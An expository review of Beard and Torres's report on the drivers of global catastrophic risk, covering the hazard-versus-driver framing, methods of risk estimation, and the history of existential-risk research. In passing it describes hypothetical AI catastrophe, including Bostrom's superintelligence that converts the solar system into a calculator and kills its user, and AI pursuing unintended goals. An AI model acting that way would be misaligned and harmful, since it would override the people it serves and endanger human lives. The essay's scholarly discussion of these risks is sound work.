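# Beard and Torres's 2020 Review of the Drivers of Global Catastrophic Risk

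## The report and the question it was written to answer

*Identifying and Assessing the Drivers of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) is a report by Simon Beard and Phil Torres for the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit in Stockholm. It covers how researchers study dangers that could kill or ruin a large part of humanity, and focuses on the "drivers" of those dangers, the underlying conditions that make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. Beard and Torres evaluated the methods then used to assess these drivers and proposed what the foundation could do to improve understanding of them.

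The report addresses the practical question of which conditions are pushing the world towards global catastrophe. Anyone with the money or power to prevent catastrophes needs to identify these conditions, using a method that other people can check. Beard and Torres concluded that the field had made too little progress towards such a method, and they blamed the field's history as well as its techniques.

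### The foundation, the centre and the authors

Laszlo Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Hungarian-born investor, created the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor. The foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history* attributes the gift to his conviction that the biggest threats to humanity stem from the world's inability to deal with them. The foundation has therefore focused mainly on governance from the start. In 2016 it launched the New Shape Prize, a competition for new ways of making decisions about global catastrophic risks, which drew more than 2,700 entries from 122 countries.

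Beard worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies how civilisation might collapse or humanity die out, and what could prevent either. Its researchers work on biological threats, environmental change, artificial intelligence and other extreme technological risks. CSER already had ties to the foundation. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, had introduced the foundation's 2017 annual report, and Beard and a colleague, Luke Kemp, met with the foundation during a visit to Stockholm in the autumn of 2019.

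Torres was at the X-Risks Institute. Ingdahl (2020), in a blog post that shares the report's title, described Torres as an author and scholar who had published widely on emerging technologies, terrorism and existential risks. Both authors have since changed their publishing names, to SJ Beard and Émile P. Torres. They used the newer names for a separate history of the field in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Torres, 2024).

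The foundation's library files the report under 2019, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) cites it as 2020 in a review of its own activities written that February. A companion report on governance by Kemp and Catherine Rhodes has the same discrepancy, so both most likely came out around the turn of the year. "Beard and Torres 2020" in a bibliography can also refer to *Ripples on the great sea of life* (2020), an earlier version of the pair's history.

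### Hazards, drivers and the size of a catastrophe

Suppose a super-volcano erupts. The eruption is the *hazard*, the event or process that does the harm. *Exposure* covers the people, places and systems within its reach. Some volcanoes have more than five million people living nearby, but a very large eruption would also cool the climate and cut harvests, so the exposed population includes people on other continents. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes those people likely to be harmed once the hazard reaches them, such as small grain reserves or reliance on a few exporting countries.

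A *driver* is a condition or process that raises the likelihood or severity of catastrophe, often through several hazards at once. Inequality between countries is a candidate. It doesn't cause volcanic eruptions, but if an eruption made harvests fail, inequality would help determine who could still buy food. Some scholars also link inequality to the outbreak of world wars, and a world war could now be a nuclear one. A nuclear war could in turn darken and cool the planet much as an eruption would. Someone who studied eruptions and nuclear war separately could miss what they have in common.

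In practice, the word "driver" is used loosely. The companion report, reprinted with the author order reversed as Rhodes and Kemp (2024), *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, defines hazards as direct threats that could cause global calamity, then discusses drivers and vulnerabilities under a single heading without clearly separating them. Rhodes and Kemp took most of their categories from the foundation's 2018 annual report but moved ecological collapse from the hazards to the drivers. They left climate change among the hazards, although the scientific framework they used to describe ecological collapse includes climate change. These choices are defensible, but a ranking of drivers will depend on them.

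Researchers also disagree about how large a global catastrophe has to be. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that gave the subject much of its vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). The foundation has used a much higher threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 780 million people in 2020. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but fall well short of the foundation's.

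Even the 10% figure means different things in different texts. Rhodes and Kemp count any risk that plausibly leads to the loss of a tenth of the population. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* refers to events that would "kill or seriously harm" that many people, which is a much easier test to meet, and adds that a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. The threshold is still unsettled, and Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe values ranging from 10% to 25%.

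*Existential risk* is the narrower idea, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An eruption that starved a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe under every definition above, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. Rhodes and Kemp broaden the idea somewhat by suggesting that a global collapse could count, since nobody knows how one would unfold in a world with weapons of mass destruction.

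### What the foundation had already published

Beard and Torres were writing for a foundation that had been issuing lists of risks for several years. The best known, *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), came out in February 2015. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter on the risks, and Dennis Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, directed the project and wrote the rest. The twelve risks were extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse, major asteroid impact, super-volcano, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, future bad global governance and unknown consequences.

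The list mixes different kinds of things. An asteroid impact is a hazard, but bad global governance looks much more like a driver, because it would make most of the other eleven risks harder to prevent or survive. The Global Challenges Foundation was aware that its risks were connected. A year later it started an annual series, and in the first volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set out to show how different risks relate to one another as well as to define each of them. AI has stayed on the foundation's lists, though sometimes as a narrower entry. A more recent report from the foundation covers five risks, including the use of AI in military decision-making.

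In the companion report, Rhodes and Kemp took the hazards more or less as given and examined what international rules and institutions existed for each. They covered eight hazards: AI, asteroid impact, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), nuclear warfare, super-volcanic eruptions, and unknown risks. They also covered two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse.

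They had little method to draw on in choosing the two drivers. They began with Kemp's list of factors behind the fall of past civilisations, because they considered those collapses the closest recurring parallel to a global catastrophe. They removed items already covered as hazards, such as disease and war, and set aside others as too theoretical to approach directly, including the idea that societies get diminishing returns from growing complexity. They then treated oligarchy as part of inequality, which left two items. This is a reasonable way to begin, and Rhodes and Kemp called it a starting point, but it involves no measurement, so it cannot show that inequality matters more than a factor they left out, or how much of any hazard's risk it accounts for.

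Their findings on governance are more solid, and show that its quality varies by hazard. The chemical weapons treaty had a supporting organisation with about 500 staff and powers of inspection, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. Arrangements for detecting asteroids and warning of them were reasonably good. There was little beyond networks of experts for super-volcanic eruptions, although Rhodes and Kemp estimated that these occur about once every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact.

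AI was among the hazards that were poorly governed in 2019, and Rhodes and Kemp singled out three forms of it that could reach catastrophic scale. The first was cyberwarfare with AI, for which they found only a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an information-security agreement among six states. The second was lethal autonomous weapons, which an existing convention on conventional weapons could have covered, but the great powers showed little interest and the talks had produced nothing. The third was "High Level Machine Intelligence", a general system with roughly human cognitive abilities, which might do harm because someone misused it or because it pursued goals its makers had not intended. No international law governed its development. Self-regulation by developers and the efforts of outside experts only partly filled the gap. In a 2017 survey that Rhodes and Kemp cite, 15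 of 45 projects were directly involved in safety research.

Rhodes and Kemp's recommendations included closer research into the relationship between drivers and hazards. They also admitted that they could not say on what basis to compare the gaps they had found, or which to fill first. Both are problems of method, which was the subject of the other report.

### The argument in outline

Beard and Torres's abstract, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reprinted in full, is about research on global catastrophic risk and names no particular hazard, not even AI. It begins with the complaint that this research has "failed to produce sufficient progress towards establishing a unified methodological framework". In other words, plenty of people were studying asteroids, pandemics and AI, but they had no common method that would let one group build on another's results.

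Beard and Torres propose that researchers stop organising their work around hazards. They write that most of the quantitative assessments they analysed typify a "hazard-focused conception of risk". They want to replace this with an approach based on a mature understanding of risk assessment and of disaster risk reduction, the field of research and policy that treats a disaster as the combined result of a hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the response. According to the abstract, this change would help to produce a shared framework. This suggests, though the abstract does not quite say so, that the focus on hazards had helped to prevent one.

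They proposed borrowing a way of thinking, since the existing institutions would have been of little use. Rhodes and Kemp observed that the UN's disaster office and the Sendai Framework, which guides its work until 2030, concentrate on natural hazards well below the scale of a global catastrophe.

Beard and Torres then ask why the field had not already matured. They attribute this to its "political, philosophical, and economic context", which they trace through five "waves" of research. This is a more serious charge than bad technique. Researchers who have merely chosen a poor method can replace it after reading a critique, but a critique alone is unlikely to change a method that suits the values of the field's founders or funders.

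The argument therefore ends with funding. Beard and Torres suggest that a "suitably committed funder" outside these constraints could transform the discipline, and that the Global Challenges Foundation was "in a uniquely strong position" to be that funder. The foundation's library entry openly lists a proposal for its future work as part of the report's purpose, but because the foundation was their client, this claim needs more outside support than the others do.

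It also depends on Beard and Torres's explanation of the habit. A reader can accept everything they say about hazards and still doubt that politics, philosophy and funding are the cause. Drivers may just be very hard to measure, as Rhodes and Kemp's improvised list suggests. In that case a new funder might still pay for useful work, but the foundation's independence from the field's usual funders would matter much less.

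## The case against estimating risk one hazard at a time

Beard and Torres base their criticism of the field's methods on their observation that most of the quantitative assessments they analysed were built around hazards. The fullest published evidence for this is in Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which appeared online in December 2019, at about the same time as the report. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They too noted that most studies divide existential risk into distinct threats, although global catastrophes tend to have several causes at once.

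In an earlier draft, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) explain how they found the claims. They started from a reading list by Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report on twelve risks, and an early version of a semi-automated database of the literature, then followed up citations and asked colleagues. Of the 32 entries in the draft's appendix, 30 each concern a single named hazard. The exceptions are a figure for human extinction in general and Pamlin and Armstrong's allowance for unknown consequences. Ten of the 32 come from Pamlin and Armstrong, so the foundation that commissioned Beard and Torres had published almost a third of these figures.

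This supports the claim, with two reservations. Beard worked on both projects, so the review is not an independent check on the report. Rowe and Beard also searched for probabilities of catastrophe and grouped the results by hazard, so they would have missed a study of inequality or weak institutions that gave no probability.

### Where the numbers came from

Every source on AI in the review relied on subjective opinion. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about various disasters, which produced a figure of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100. Vincent Müller and Bostrom later asked 550 people with different backgrounds in AI to suppose that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes. The 170 who replied gave the worst outcome, labelled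 an existential catastrophe, a mean of 18%. Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to 352 machine-learning researchers and reported a median of 5%.

The last two figures are closer than they look, since a few very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median. All three predate today's AI systems and are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative, and therefore hard to use for setting priorities.

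Estimates of the risk of nuclear war could draw on at least some history. In 2008 Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 would end in a world war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three had become the Cuban crisis, so he multiplied by a third. Relying on the opinions of people who had been involved in 1962, he put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

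Rowe and Beard point out that the first number depends on what counts as a starting event. Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 because he did not want to seem alarmist. Anthony Barrett and colleagues later built a more elaborate model of accidental war between the United States and Russia, but took their frequency of crises from Hellman's count. They were 90% confident that the annual probability of such a war lay between 0.001% and 7%.

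The widest disagreement was over laboratory research on more transmissible forms of influenza. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from four accidental infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, a 0.2% chance of infection per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would spread globally, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year of such work. Ron Fouchier used the same two steps but argued that the historical record did not reflect the safety measures in the laboratories concerned. He estimated the risk at no more than about three in a trillion per worker per year. Beard and colleagues put the gap between the two estimates at a factor of more than ten million.

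### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard and colleagues sorted the available methods into ten types and rated each on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and *uncertainty* is how well it handles and reports what is unknown. *Accessibility* is whether a small research group could apply it, and *usefulness* is whether its results help people choose and explain policies. The ratings are informal judgements ranging from very low to high.

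| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Extend past frequencies with a simple calculation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Work back from a failure through the events that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
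| Bayesian networks | Link events by how much each changes the chance of the next | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuse climate, disease or asteroid models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Ask one expert | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Give some experts' answers more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
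| Structured elicitation | Have experts give reasons and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything, and the three strongest (Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation) are all hard for a small group to use, so Beard and colleagues did not recommend one method for every purpose. They wanted more structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's reasons and then answer again. They suggested it for AI, where loosely structured surveys were common, and for the Global Challenges Foundation if it ever updated Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, which had not been produced by a transparent method.

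Their harshest finding was that researchers kept repeating poorly made estimates when better ones existed. One widely cited figure for super-volcanic eruptions was higher than most other estimates, and volcanologists often considered it pessimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned readers to take the results of the 2008 conference survey "with a grain of salt", yet the sources for Pamlin and Armstrong's AI estimate of 0–10% over the next century include that survey and a blog post with its comments. Torres had contributed to the problem too. A 2016 article by Torres put super-volcanic eruptions capable of causing a "volcanic winter" at about one every 50,000 years, and Rowe and Beard noted that it gave no source.

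Some risk figures were never meant as predictions. In his 2006 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern used a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. According to Rowe and Beard, he picked a figure that his audience would not think too low. Comparing it with an estimate of asteroid risk would be a mistake.

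Beard and colleagues attributed much of this to researchers' concern for their reputations. A researcher who admits uncertainty may look less credible, and one who sets out each step of an argument makes it easier for others to find a mistake. Researchers could fix these faults in how they make estimates while still studying hazards separately. The review strengthens Beard and Torres's case that the field lacked common standards, but it doesn't by itself show that the focus on individual hazards was to blame.

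### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in the journal *Futures* later in 2020. Baum called the review "excellent" and set out to build on it. The reply's main addition was to separate two probabilities that a single figure can run together:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to bring down civilisation or worse. P₂ depends on how well the survivors cope, so estimating it takes a different kind of research.

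Pamlin and Armstrong's figures show how much can depend on P₂. They gave a 5% chance over a century of a nuclear war big enough to start a chain of events that might end in permanent collapse or extinction, and a 0.005% chance of a war that actually ends that way, which implies a P₂ of one in a thousand. For a global pandemic they also gave 5% for the first step, but only 0.0001% for the final outcome, which implies a P₂ of one in 50,000. On these estimates, the two hazards are equally likely to start such a chain, but nuclear war is 50 times as likely to end in permanent collapse or extinction.

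Baum also re-examined the ten methods and found that the ones that were easier to use tended to give worse results. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought the field could easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results. This is plausible, because many of the faults they had found would take little work to fix, for example by stating a range and explaining where a number came from.

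More basically, Baum questioned in the reply whether probabilities are needed at all. He argued that decisions only sometimes depend on them, and that analysts should start from the decisions people actually face. Beard and colleagues agreed that context mattered. In their review, they had defended quantification because people have to set priorities and weigh one risk against another, for instance when a technology could both reduce and create danger.

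### What a hazard needs to become a catastrophe

Disaster risk reduction gives a fuller description of Baum's second step. In the influenza example, the hazard is the escaped virus, exposure depends on how many people it can reach, and vulnerability depends on their immunity and hospitals. The response includes tracing, quarantine and vaccines. It can also make things worse, as when governments panic and stop exporting food or medicine.

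Disaster researchers often write risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If one factor is close to zero, so is the risk, even if the others are large. For example, an earthquake in an uninhabited desert is not a disaster because nobody is exposed to it. A government can therefore reduce risk by lowering any of the three factors. Even if it can't prevent a volcanic eruption, it can make people less vulnerable by storing grain.

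Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), a group mostly from Beard's centre, had adapted this kind of thinking to global catastrophes. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* proposed describing each scenario by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. A critical system is something people need to survive, such as a working body, a stable climate or a food supply. In the influenza case, the virus attacks the body, travel and breathing spread it, and the failures might include a laboratory that hid its accident.

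Scenarios that look unrelated can cause harm in the same way. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests, so one programme to produce food without much sunlight would help with all three, while a better telescope would help only with the asteroid.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas went further in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that researchers had paid too much attention to dramatic hazards with a single origin and too little to vulnerabilities and exposures. A society might be ruined by a combination of social, economic and environmental weaknesses, without any single catastrophic event. Avin and colleagues' scheme still describes catastrophe scenarios, whereas Liu, Lauta and Maas wanted researchers to study a society's weaknesses even when nobody can yet say what will exploit them.

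Cremer and Kemp agree with this criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They call the field's threat-based models "simplistic" and say that these models take the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. Kemp is a close colleague, having also co-written the companion report on governance.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following figures are made up and do not come from Beard and Torres. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of occurring over some period. If it occurs, it has a 50% chance of spreading globally, and if it spreads, there is a 20% chance that the response fails. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%.

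Now suppose international cooperation breaks down. Governments share less information and inspect one another less, so the chance of the hazard rises to 15%. They also compete for supplies after the hazard strikes, so the chance that the response fails rises to 40%. The chance of global spread stays at 50%. The risk is now 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 3%.

| | Hazard occurs | Spreads globally | Response fails | Catastrophe |
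|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation holds | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Cooperation fails | 15% | 50% | 40% | 3% |

Someone who tracked only the hazard would see its probability rise by half, while the risk of catastrophe had tripled. They would probably also choose the wrong remedy. Bringing the hazard's probability back down to 10% would cut the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, while repairing the response would cut it to 1.5%, even if the hazard's probability stayed at 15%.

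The gap grows with more hazards. If three independent hazards had these numbers, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 3% to nearly 9%. In a list of hazards, this would appear as three separate changes for three groups of specialists to investigate, even though one breakdown had caused them all.

A careful specialist could account for cooperation in each estimate and correctly arrive at 3% for each of the three hazards. But a funder still couldn't see from the list that all three risks had risen for the same reason, or that one project might lower them all.

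### The difficulty of measuring drivers

Drivers are much harder to define and measure than hazards. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's size and orbit, and count the asteroids that come near the Earth. To measure international cooperation, a researcher must first decide whether it means treaties signed, treaties obeyed or something less formal, and another researcher may well decide differently. Drivers also reinforce one another. Inequality and weak cooperation may each make the other worse, so an analyst who ranks the two can easily count the same effect twice. The result in the illustration depends entirely on the rises from 10% to 15% and from 20% to 40%, and it is hard to think of a dataset that would supply either.

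The best reply is that estimates of hazards already contain guesses about drivers, usually unstated. Hellman's estimate of a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is a guess about how leaders behave under pressure. The ten-million-fold gap between Fouchier's estimate and that of Lipsitch and Inglesby came mainly from disagreement about laboratory safety and vaccines, which are matters of prevention and response, and had little to do with the virus itself. Stating these assumptions would not make them more certain, but it would let other people challenge them and see when several estimates relied on the same one.

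A simple fault tree treats its branches as independent, which is wrong if one driver affects several of them. An existing tool, the Bayesian network, can represent such a common cause and update the whole calculation when new evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues thought these networks very promising, but reported that nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly. They also noted the main reason for caution, which is that a network needs a probability for every link, so where evidence is sparse the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting numbers.

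Rowe and Beard observed that setting priorities may require only ranking risks by likelihood, not exact probabilities. A funder who knew that cooperation affected two of the three steps for several hazards would have good reason to pay for research on it. But the funder would not yet know whether cooperation mattered more than inequality or ecological collapse, and could not find out from the review of estimates or the newer classifications.

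## Why the field developed as it did, and the proposal for a funder

Researchers may have preferred to study hazards simply because drivers are hard to measure. Beard and Torres also blamed the field's history, but the abstract reprinted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk does not name their five "waves" of research. In their separate history, *Ripples on the great sea of life*, they make a similar case at length but count only three waves, after a prehistory of science fiction and scientists' warnings. Counting the fiction and the warnings as one wave each would make five, but this is a guess at how they reached that number.

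Beard and Torres treat each wave in their history as a paradigm in the sense of the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish waves by their definitions, values, classifications and methods. They also warn that a wave is not a social group and that a new wave does not replace an old one. Many scholars have moved between waves without noticing any great change of mind. For instance, Owen Cotton-Barratt co-wrote a definition that Beard and Torres assign to the second wave and, five years later, a classification they assign to the third.

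### Where the focus on hazards came from

After the Second World War, scientists began to warn that their own discoveries could end civilisation. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein did so in a 1955 manifesto on hydrogen bombs, and Carl Sagan and four colleagues in a 1983 study of "nuclear winter". These scientists usually traced a single chain of cause and effect, such as from nuclear war to darkened skies and failed harvests. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", because it sorts risks by their main cause.

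These scientists often opposed measures that would have made people less vulnerable, such as civil defence and famine relief. They doubted that the measures would work, and feared that protecting people would weaken efforts to control the dangerous research.

This complicates Beard and Torres's explanation. The method of studying one hazard at a time came from people who wanted disarmament and, in many cases, some form of world government. People who wanted to colonise space then adopted it largely unchanged. Convenience probably helps explain why the method survived such a change of politics, since a single causal chain is easy to model and suggests an obvious place to intervene.

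### The transhumanist wave

Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Its definition of existential risk was close to the one given earlier but concerned the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. Two values explain the emphasis on potential. Total utilitarians believe that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

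Together they make the future look enormously valuable. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people, or 10²³ people per century in total. He put the figure at 10³⁸ if computers ran simulated minds. Compared with these numbers, a war or an epidemic that humanity survives seems minor.

Bostrom classified existential risks by how they end:

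- A *bang* is a sudden extinction.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but never become posthuman.
- In a *shriek*, they reach only a narrow and undesirable form of posthumanity.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what was worth having.

For practical work, researchers still returned to studying causes. They also used anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from one's own place in history. In the "doomsday argument", a person reasons as if chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. If 200 billion people will ever live, the chance of having any given place among the first 100 billion births is 500 times what it would be if 100 trillion people will ever live. Its conclusion is that people underestimate the chance of early extinction. Most researchers outside the field have been sceptical of the argument.

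The researchers saw AI as a danger. Bostrom, for example, imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. But the posthuman future that was their goal seemed to require such technologies, so they wanted to learn how to develop them safely. Beard and Torres think these values confined the field to a few technological risks and put off potential collaborators who did not share them.

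### The longtermist wave

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their movement grew quickly after 2009, at first with a focus on global poverty. Many members later turned to the distant future, because most of the people who will ever exist will probably live then. They called this view *longtermism*. Longtermists need not be transhumanists, and they can value art or science as well as happiness, but Beard and Torres report that most effective altruists were utilitarians or close to it.

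In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord redefined an existential risk as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They wanted to include terrible but impermanent cases, such as a global dictatorship that eventually falls.

The calculation gives great weight to the far future. Bostrom has suggested that it could contain 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life. Someone who gives that figure a 1% chance of being right should still expect 10⁵² years. Lowering the probability of losing them by one in a billion billion would then be worth 10³⁴ years, while everyone alive today has fewer than 10¹² years left in total. Critics can take this as a reason to reject the method, since the same logic would have us pay a stranger who promises a large enough miracle, even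 if he is obviously lying.

Effective altruists ranked problems by how important and neglected they were, and by how much extra work would help. According to Beard and Torres, this favoured AI because far fewer people were working on how to give a superintelligent machine human values than on nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because longtermists thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. A minority looked instead at "s-risks", futures with suffering on an astronomical scale.

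Their methods relied on Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to be updated with evidence. On this view, a researcher can always assign a probability, however little is known, so surveys, toy models and personal best guesses became common.

The movement also brought money, which supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, including Beard's own centre in 2012, where researchers developed an alternative approach. But Beard and Torres think the movement also constrained the field. They suggest some researchers may have kept criticism of effective altruism to themselves for fear of losing resources, though they admit this is hard to verify.

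### The systems wave

Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, which studies how catastrophes arise from connected systems. An early example is a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh. They took the idea of planetary boundaries, limits on how far people can safely alter the Earth, and asked at what point humanity could no longer adapt to the changes.

This wave has no agreed definition of existential risk. Some of its researchers write simply of extinction or collapse, and others prefer the broader idea of global catastrophic risk. Their values differ too. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, argues that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of what it would do to living people, not because a vast posthuman future would be lost. On this view, catastrophes that humanity survives matter for the same reason, so there is no sharp line between them and existential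 ones.

Kuhlemann also contrasts "sexy" risks with "unsexy" ones. A sexy risk, such as a hostile AI, strikes suddenly, falls within an established discipline and appeals to people's pride in human ingenuity. Topsoil loss is unsexy because it is slow, spans several disciplines and results from ordinary economic life.

The wave's classifications follow from this interest in conditions, and include the schemes based on critical systems and vulnerabilities described earlier and Torres's classification of the people or machines that might cause a catastrophe, from apocalyptic terrorists to a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Its researchers use systems theory to look for feedback loops and sudden shifts, and draw on experts from many fields. AI remains a concern, but they also study nearer problems, such as malicious use and the effects of increasingly powerful systems on society.

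Beard and Torres say the wave rose partly because the field's earlier growth attracted earth scientists, disaster researchers and others. The older context may have slowed this work but did not prevent it.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, first appeared in 2021 and made a fuller case that values shape the field's methods. Both were insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Beard's centre. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They considered it by far the most influential in the field and could find no coherent alternative.

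Much of Cremer and Kemp's argument is about definitions. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it dies in a nuclear war, but also if it lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would regard these as equally bad.

Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems more neutral because it leaves "potential" undefined. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first, then decide what to do with its future in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who puts freedom or equality first may not.

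They argue that such assumptions also affect policy. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet recommended research on safe general AI over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this advice assumes either that the technology is inevitable or that its benefits are worth the danger.

Cremer and Kemp also show that techno-utopian values are unusual. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They accept that a minority view may be correct, but think it risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on one.

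Their evidence about funding is weaker. *Democratising Risk* reports that philanthropists have given institutions in the field hundreds of millions of dollars, that rich donors often hold advisory positions, and that a head of Open Philanthropy, a key funder, held similar views. Donors may have either shaped the research or funded research they already agreed with.

In a more personal forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish, and over whether effective altruist funders would then refuse to support them or their institutions. Her account is evidence that people feared losing funding, and this fear can change what they write even if no funder ever refuses support.

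Longtermists have a serious answer on values, arguing that many moral views give reasons to prevent extinction, including duties between generations and the virtues a civilisation ought to have. Some have also worked on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, for instance by weighting each theory by its probability. Cremer and Kemp welcome that work, but note that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the other theories when the calculation includes huge future populations.

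The two sides mostly agree about extinction. Cremer and Kemp think most people would want to avoid it, and people can support a programme to deflect asteroids without agreeing about the far future. The disagreement matters much more for collapse, stagnation and dystopia.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is public deliberation about which risks are worth taking. Effective altruists have objected that if donors needed a consensus before making a grant, they could no longer back long shots or find causes that most people overlook. Existential risk was once such a cause, so this is a good argument against choosing grants by consensus. It is a weaker argument against public deliberation over policy, where the people who bear the consequences are rarely the donors.

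### The foundation as funder

Beard and Torres proposed a new source of funding. The abstract gives little of their reasoning, but their history of the field suggests how this might help. A funder with no commitment to transhumanism or to maximising future value would be freer to support research on slow, messy risks, which Kuhlemann thought existing centres were poorly organised and funded to study. It could also pay for methods that a small group could not afford, and Baum concluded that better analyses would need large investments.

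A funder might also support groundwork that researchers across the field could use. Beard and a large group of colleagues had already used volunteers and machine learning to build a shared bibliography of the field. In its first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

It is less clear what Beard and Torres wanted the foundation to do in practice. Neither their abstract nor the foundation's library entry gives a budget, a grant programme or a first project.

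The foundation was part of the history that Beard and Torres describe, though it had its own endowment and an interest in governance. Cotton-Barratt, who co-authored the longtermist definition, was the first-named author of the foundation's 2016 report. Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the foundation lists Ord and Vincent Müller, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, among the people involved. Beard and Torres cite that report as an example of second-wave methods.

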